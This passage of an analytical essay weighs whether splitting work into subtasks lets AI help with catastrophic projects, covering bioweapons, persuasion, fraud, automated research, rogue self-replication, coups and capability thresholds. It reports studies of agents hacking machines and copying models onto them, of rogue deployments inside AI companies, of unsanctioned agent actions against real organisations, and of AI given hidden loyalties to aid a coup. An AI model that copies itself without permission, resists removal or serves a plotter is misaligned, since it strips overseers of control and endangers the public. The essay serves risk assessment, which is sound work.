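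A biological weapon requires many physical steps to succeed in sequence. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that if each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing them all is less than 1%. AI helps with the research and planning, but most of the difficult steps are manual and depend on the particular organism. Secrecy makes these steps even harder, because a secret laboratory risks exposure if it calls a technician to repair a broken machine.

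By the same arithmetic, modest help matters if it reaches every step. Raising each of the seven chances from 50% to 70% would raise the overall chance from 0.8% to 8%. Active Site's trial was too small to rule out modest gains at each step.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published more worrying results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). It also says that novices with AI succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks in AISI's internal studies, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. In Active Site's trial, however, heavier users did no better at cell culture. AISI gives no figures for its laboratory studies, and motivated people may both ask more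 questions and work more carefully, so its finding is weak evidence that the advice caused the success. Making a pandemic pathogen still seems to resist splitting when a novice is in charge. A trained biologist already has some of the skill a novice lacks, but there is very little evidence about how much AI would help a biologist.

The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the nuclear material. Producing it takes large industrial plants, which AI labour can't replace and other governments can look for. The design is less of an obstacle, as the three young physicists showed in the 1960s, though nobody tested their design. AI could therefore help a state that already has the material much more than a small group that doesn't. Chemical weapons need far less industry. Aum Shinrikyo made and used one, though it released the chemical badly. These cases are good evidence about the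 obstacles people faced without AI, but there is little evidence about AI itself, since AISI's published chemistry results come from written questions and don't test production.

### Persuasion and fraud

Persuasion splits well because each conversation is independent of the others. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

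The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. One version of GPT-4o moved opinion by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by a model. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

A worker in such a campaign would need only a very short brief. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average, so it hardly matters that a new run knows nothing about the person. An instruction to supply facts and evidence helped most, making models 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to be persuasive. It also made their claims less accurate.

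A campaign also might not need a large model to write its messages. A small open model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching or beating an earlier version of GPT-4o, when software generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and picked the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. The second model provides the kind of inexpensive check that makes work easy to split. But it was a version of GPT-4o, so the experiment doesn't show that small models could do the whole job.

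The harder step is reaching people. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants to take part, but a real campaign has to draw people into a conversation. Suppose a campaign gets 5% of voters to have one conversation, moves each of them by 10 points, and 40% of that shift lasts a month. A month later, average opinion across the electorate has moved by 0.2 points. That might decide a very close vote, though an opposing campaign could use the same models to cancel the shift.

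People might also change their answers in a survey without changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) weakens this objection because it found sizeable effects on political behaviour in experiments. However, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot gained almost exactly as much accurate knowledge as people who searched the internet. AISI has also seen no sign so far that better persuasion by AI has increased belief in misinformation outside experiments. The chatbot users were looking for information, so their results are only weak evidence about models instructed to persuade.

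Fraud can be split up by victim. Deceiving one person for months requires consistency, but a file on each victim can supply most of the information needed for the next run, and a fraudster who loses one victim can turn to another. Collecting the money is probably harder, since banks look for suspicious payments and learn from past cases. Neither fraud nor persuasion is likely to be catastrophic alone, but both could fund or help prepare something that is.

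### Automated AI research

Faster AI research could bring forward every other danger, because better models would weaken the remaining obstacles sooner. Much of this work can already be split into subtasks. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase, according to the June 2026 Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. Anthropic warned that AI could eventually design and build its own successors with little human input, and argued for keeping the option to slow or pause development.

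The share of code AI writes doesn't measure how much research it can do without human direction. People still supplied the main ideas behind OpenAI's newest models, and the TASTE results also suggest that choosing what to work on is the bottleneck.

In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR set a demanding standard for automated research: AI that makes researchers more than ten times as fast, or otherwise causes a very rapid rise in capabilities. For a tenfold speed-up, everything people still do has to fit into a tenth of the original time. By Amdahl's law, an AI that did 80% of the work instantly would make research only five times faster. METR argued that reading and correcting AI-written code in detail would probably take more than a tenth of the original time in at least some areas. A tenfold speed-up would therefore require AI to do almost all of the engineering,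 with very little human review.

How close the companies are to that standard is disputed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and question framing, and noted that its own research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The criticism is about the report's argument and doesn't establish whether Anthropic's conclusion was right.

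Resistance to splitting protects less in AI research than in the other scenarios, because AI companies already employ people with the judgment that AI lacks. Those people can choose the research directions and give the remaining work to AI. AI's lack of judgment may therefore delay research without human direction for some time but do little to prevent a large speed-up in research that people direct.

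### An AI that copies itself and survives

An AI operating without permission would have to obtain computing power, install copies of itself and keep them running while people tried to shut them down. METR calls this rogue replication and considers it one of two main precursors to an AI takeover, along with automated research.

RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, tests the component skills of self-replication separately. The institute reports that on 11 of the benchmark's 20 tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by the summer of 2025. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access. The tasks are simplified, and a model that can do each one might still fail to combine them.

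In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, instructed agents to break into a computer and set up a working copy of a model there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) succeeded 6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) 81%. These agents installed an open-weight model because they had no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In another test, a small open model copied itself onto a machine in each of three other countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no help after the researchers started it.

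The open models risked filling their context, so two agents split the work. The first broke into the target, and the second started with a fresh context and did the copying. With the largest open model, the first agent gained full control of the target in 64% of runs, but the second found the files it had to copy in only 26%, and 19% ended with a working copy. Air and colleagues found that the handover caused the largest drop in success. Claude Opus 4.6 did the whole task in a single session, but it is also a stronger model, so the comparison can't show how much avoiding the handover helped.

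Each target had one deliberate, easy weakness and no defences. Offensive security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He also said that a model moving 100 gigabytes through a company's network at every step would be very easy to notice.

A smaller model on cheap household devices might avoid both problems. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic on hardware such as television boxes. One small model got a model running on 8 of 9 types of device. Small models could do many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. The larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. If small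 models keep improving at their past rate, they will reach that level by the end of 2026.

Critics objected that the experiments didn't show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The tests also left out some security steps, The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was troubled by the prospect of a program that improvises its way into new devices and has no central service to switch off. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought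 the scenario worth considering but said nobody yet knows how likely it is.

An AI that can copy itself will grow in number only if each copy produces more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it. If 6% of attempts succeed, a copy has to survive for about 17 attempts to replace itself, compared with one or two if 81% succeed. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to take days to double in number. If it doubled every three days, defenders would have to remove about a fifth of the copies each day to stop the growth. That would be difficult on millions of devices whose owners never check them, but manufacturers and internet providers might be able to act on many at once.

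To survive long term, agents would have to handle investigators who adapt. METR assessed a related danger with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it highly robust. METR expected the robustness agents could achieve to increase substantially within months. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the advocacy newsletter Secure AI Now, attributes this weakness to poor reliability and strategic judgment when facing a serious investigation. Companies could silently withdraw from METR's assessment and ask METR to redact their information, so it is somewhat less complete than an independent audit.

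Agents have already taken some of the steps outside simulations. The UK AI Security Institute disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) writes that agents have already broken into systems and out of test environments, but that full escape is still hypothetical. So copying itself onto weakly defended machines is no longer much of an obstacle for an agent, though surviving a determined effort to remove it probably still is.

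### Seizing a state

The bottleneck in taking over a state is getting enough people to obey. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through a society. Separate AI runs can draft plans, produce propaganda and sort surveillance data. But an orchestrator can't divide the job of winning an army's obedience into independent subtasks, because each officer's choice depends on what they expect the others to do, and the existing government is trying to keep them loyal.

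A plot that needs many people is also hard to hide. If it takes 200 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, it stays secret about 13% of the time. With 10 people, it stays secret about 90% of the time.

AI could remove this bottleneck by replacing the people. Forethought, a research organisation, describes three ways this might happen. A leader could staff the army and government with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a hidden loyalty, which those systems would then pass on to later generations. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and cyberattack. The plotters might not have to replace everyone, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

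All three routes need AI far more capable than 2025's, and the first two also need governments or armies to deploy it widely. Forethought cited a common view that AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. Paul Christiano's six-month warning implies a much shorter timetable. No experiment directly addresses the question, so the evidence is weaker than for any other scenario. The people best placed to try are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies, who already control some of the institutions that an outsider would have to win over.

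### How much protection does resistance give?

Resistance to splitting stops mattering when one model can do the whole project. Compare two projects that would each take a skilled person L hours. One has a decomposed horizon of D hours, and the other doesn't split at all. If failed pieces are easy to catch and repeat, a model with a time horizon of about D hours is enough for the first project, while the second needs a horizon of about L hours. When horizons double every m days, resistance delays the second project by

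m × log₂(L/D)

For a 2,000-hour project, with a decomposed horizon of 16 hours and METR's doubling time of 131 days, the delay is about 913 days, or two and a half years.

This is a rough guide. Work that resists splitting is often also hard to check, and models have been improving more slowly at judgment than at coding, which would lengthen the delay. But a combined ability can appear quickly once the separate skills are in place. One Claude model completed 6% of Palisade's runs, and one from nine months later completed 81%.

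Tasks that resist being split hold back weak models most, because weak models have to split the work, as the open models in Palisade's tests did. A group limited to cheap or open models would have to keep splitting work for longer than a leading AI company would.

The source of the resistance also affects how long the protection lasts. The need for coherent judgment may protect for the shortest time, since a model that can follow a whole project doesn't have to write down its reasons for a successor. A live adversary can improve along with the attacker if defenders get the same models. Scarce materials remain scarce however long a model can work, and manual skill remains necessary until robots or hired services can supply it. The need for human cooperation lasts as long as institutions rely on people.

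A project that splits into short tasks can become dangerous long before any model's time horizon reaches the project's length. At METR's growth rate, Greenblatt's factor of 20 for easily checked software implies that models could do such a project in pieces about 19 months before their time horizon, as METR measures it, reached the full length.

Defenders may then have little time to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when it becomes practical for malicious users. In late 2025, it estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months overall, depending on the test. Safeguards on open models are also easy to remove, so the buffer for a dangerous project that can be split may last only a few months after the first closed model can reliably do the subtasks.

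### Thresholds based on task length

In November 2025, METR used task length as a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a company or regulator requires stronger safeguards. It projected that OpenAI's models would have horizons below 20 hours for the next six months, even if they improved unusually fast, and judged this too short for rogue replication or a tenfold speed-up in research. Estimates for today's strongest models are 30 to 40 hours, so that judgment doesn't cover them, though METR didn't say what horizon would be long enough.

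For projects that split, a threshold set at the full length of the project would be reached much too late. The relevant length is that of the longest piece that can't be split. Testers would have to measure it with a good scaffold, automatic checks and repeated runs, since a single unaided attempt understates what an organised group could do. They would also need to test cheap open models. If 16-hour pieces are enough for a 2,000-hour project, a 2,000-hour threshold would wrongly class models as safe while the length of task they can complete doubles seven times.

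For projects that resist splitting, the full length is a better starting point, but a long horizon on tidy software tasks is still weak evidence about the bottleneck. METR noted that agents that could solve many hour-long coding problems also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. A biological threshold needs evidence from laboratory trials, including trials with skilled people, and a threshold for infrastructure attacks needs tests against defenders who respond. For coups, a limit on deployment may be more useful than any test of ability. Forethought recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

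How companies treat autonomous replication shows why it matters which step they measure. Anthropic at first listed it as an ability that would trigger stronger safeguards, downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up releases, according to Air and colleagues. Those decisions are easier to defend if survival is the bottleneck and copying alone does little harm. But the companies would then need to test whether copies can survive while people try to remove them, which neither RepliBench nor Palisade's experiments do.
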